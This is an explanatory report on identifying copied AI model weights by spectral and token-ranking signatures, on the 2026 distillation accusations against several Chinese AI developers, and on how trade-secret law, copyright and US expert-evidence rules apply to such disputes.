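Finlayson and colleagues tested 100 token rankings from a checkpoint of Pythia 70M, a small open model with a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens and 512-entry vectors. Only that checkpoint could have produced the full rankings. After one training step, which changed no weight by more than about 0.0001, the model could not have produced any of them. Lowering the numerical precision of the weights also destroyed the signature.

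The ranking signature is therefore an excellent test of whether two models are identical, but a poor test of whether one descends from the other. It could establish whether a supposedly leaked file is a company's secret model, or whether the checkpoint a suspect gives a neutral expert is the one behind its interface. The suspect would have to hand over the exact version it serves, because even a quantized copy would fail the test.

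Forging the signature seems very hard. Finlayson and colleagues prove that finding a matrix to fit a given set of rankings is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. When they tried to fit 48 rankings from a 128-by-64 matrix, they succeeded in three of five attempts, but the fitted matrices could not produce any of 2,000 further rankings from the original. They caution that the proof concerns the worst case and doesn't guarantee cryptographic security.

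All three signatures depend on weights at the end of the model, not in its blocks, so which weights the developer trains determines whether the signatures survive fine-tuning. Fine-tuning with low-rank adapters often leaves the final matrix unchanged.

| Signature | What the suspect's interface must reveal | If fine-tuning leaves the final matrix unchanged | If fine-tuning changes the final matrix |
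|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace | Token probabilities | Survives | Shifts, perhaps only slightly |
| Ellipse | Token probabilities | Survives if the final normalisation scales are also unchanged | Shifts, perhaps only slightly |
| Token rankings | A long list of tokens in order | Survives | Lost after one step for full rankings |

Shorter rankings might give a rough measure of relatedness. For each ranking, Finlayson and colleagues found the smallest number of top tokens whose order another model could not reproduce. This number was generally higher for more similar models. For one ranking from OLMo 3 8B, tested against the version fine-tuned to follow instructions, it was 2,481, or 61% of the vector size. For a Pythia model trained on different data, half of the rankings could not be reproduced once they reached 370 tokens, or 72% of its vector size. These models differ too much for a fair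 comparison, but the figures don't support using the number to test ancestry without baseline scores from independent models.

### The 2026 distillation accusations

The most prominent accusations of 2026 concerned outputs, not weights. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, then training their own models on those exchanges. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. None of the three had replied publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

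Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts and 28.8 million exchanges between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba illicitly distilled its models*. By September, Anthropic had raised its allegation to nearly 200 million exchanges in five campaigns, and it attributed 151 million of them to Alibaba (Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude*, 2026).

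The US government made similar claims. In April, Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official, warned in a memo of "industrial-scale" campaigns (Axios, 2026, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*). In July he accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). In September the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and says that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

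Anthropic based its attribution on internet addresses, request metadata, shared payment methods and similar traces. It says it linked some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic published a summary but not the logs. If the logs support these claims, they are good evidence of who sent the queries but weaker evidence of what the developers did with the answers.

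Parts of the advisory are hard to reconcile with public release dates. It says that DeepSeek distilled models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out. The list for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b, but Moonshot would not have needed covert access to that model because OpenAI had published its weights. These problems don't refute the main accusation, but they are a reason to ask for the underlying records.

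Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, replied to Kratsios that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that building a frontier model in 15 days would be a world record (华尔街见闻, *白宫高官指控Kimi"偷师"Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). This is a good argument against Fable's outputs having shaped most of K3's training, but it doesn't rule out a final round of fine-tuning on them. Outside researchers also said that the government had shown no evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*).

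China's foreign ministry called the advisory's claims "unfounded accusations or smears" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run *Global Times*). Anthropic and the US agencies also call distillation legitimate in general, but they object to false accounts, evasion of regional restrictions and breach of the terms of use. Antipov notes that the advisory presents the agencies' position rather than facts established by a court.

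Comparing weights would not settle any of this. If Moonshot trained K3 from its own random weights, a comparison with Claude would find no weight ancestry, whether or not Moonshot used Claude's answers as training data. Because that result is equally likely either way, its likelihood ratio is 1 and it would leave the odds unchanged. Nobody has accused Moonshot of copying Claude's weights, so publishing a negative weight test would not rebut the accusation that it trained on Claude's answers.

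Better evidence would connect particular answers to the training data. The agencies recommend that US companies make their responses to suspected distillers less useful by subtly altering them. If a distinctive alteration later appeared in a released model, it would also suggest that the developer had trained on those responses, though the developer might have obtained them through a third party.

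### Trade secrets and copyright

Taking secret weights and distilling a model through its public interface raise different legal questions. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information that is valuable because others don't know it and can't readily discover it by proper means, provided its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The unreleased weights of a commercial model fit this description well. Disputes over open models usually have to rely on licences or copyright, because weights in a public repository aren't secret.

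The Act also requires misappropriation. Someone who acquires a secret is liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that it came through improper means, such as theft, bribery, misrepresentation or a breach of a duty of secrecy. Independent derivation and reverse engineering are lawful. A strong weight match can show that the suspect model's developer did not derive the weights independently, but it is not evidence of what the developer knew.

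Distillation is harder to classify. A developer accused of it could say it was reverse engineering, but the accuser could argue that opening thousands of false accounts was misrepresentation. In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), a US appeals court held that using a bot to take millions of insurance quotes from a public website could be improper, even though anyone could look up a single quote. A model's answers aren't a stored database, so it's unclear how far that reasoning would apply to distillation.

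The copyright status of weights is unsettled. The US Copyright Act protects "original works of authorship" but not processes or systems, and US courts require a human author. People choose the data, the architecture and the training settings, but an optimiser calculates the weights. A developer could argue that those choices are creative enough for copyright, or that weights fall under the Act's definition of a computer program, which covers instructions that a computer uses directly or indirectly to bring about a result. The accused could reply that a mechanical process produced the weights, and that the expense of training is irrelevant because the Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural* (1991) that effort alone doesn't qualify a work for copyright.

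If weights have no copyright, an open model's licence may bind only people who agreed to it as a contract. Someone who got the same file from a third party might have no obligation to the original developer.

### Spectral statistics as expert evidence

In US federal courts, an examiner's testimony has to satisfy Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. Since December 2023, the rule has explicitly required the side calling the expert to show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the court, rests on sufficient facts or data, uses reliable methods, and applies them reliably to the case. *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) lists factors for judging reliability, and *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) lets judges adapt them for technical experts.

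Spectral methods do well on *Daubert*'s first factor, whether others can test the technique. Public repositories contain many models of known ancestry, and anyone with the files can repeat the calculation. But most of these models' developers made no attempt to hide that ancestry, so success on them is weaker evidence that the methods would identify a copy someone had tried to disguise.

The methods have a short record of peer review and publication, since most date from 2025 or 2026. They have sometimes done poorly in outside tests. For example, GhostSpec gave unrelated models higher scores than real descendants. If an expert cites only the developers' results, the other side will probably bring up such tests.

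The known or potential error rate is probably the hardest factor to satisfy. The rate for GATE comes from 90 overlapping pairs, and nobody appears to have measured one for stable rank alone. The exact test based on reordered neurons is much easier to defend on this factor, because its false-match rate follows from stated assumptions about training.

Under *Daubert*, courts also consider whether standards control how experts use the technique. No common standard fixes which matrices to include, whether to fold normalisation scales, or where to set the threshold. An expert can partly make up for this by writing down the whole procedure before seeing the suspect's weights and giving it to both sides.

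The last factor is general acceptance among specialists. Nobody disputes how to calculate singular values, but the inference from similar spectra to copied weights is less settled. The *SoK* survey describes the reliability of model fingerprinting as uncertain. General acceptance matters even more in states such as New York, which still use the older *Frye* test based on it.

Under the Supreme Court's decision in *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), judges may exclude an expert's opinion, even one based on a reliable method, if the gap between the opinion and the data is too great. An examiner with a strong, calibrated match could testify that the suspect model probably inherited weights from the reference model or from a common source. Testimony that the suspect model's developer stole the weights would need evidence beyond the spectra.
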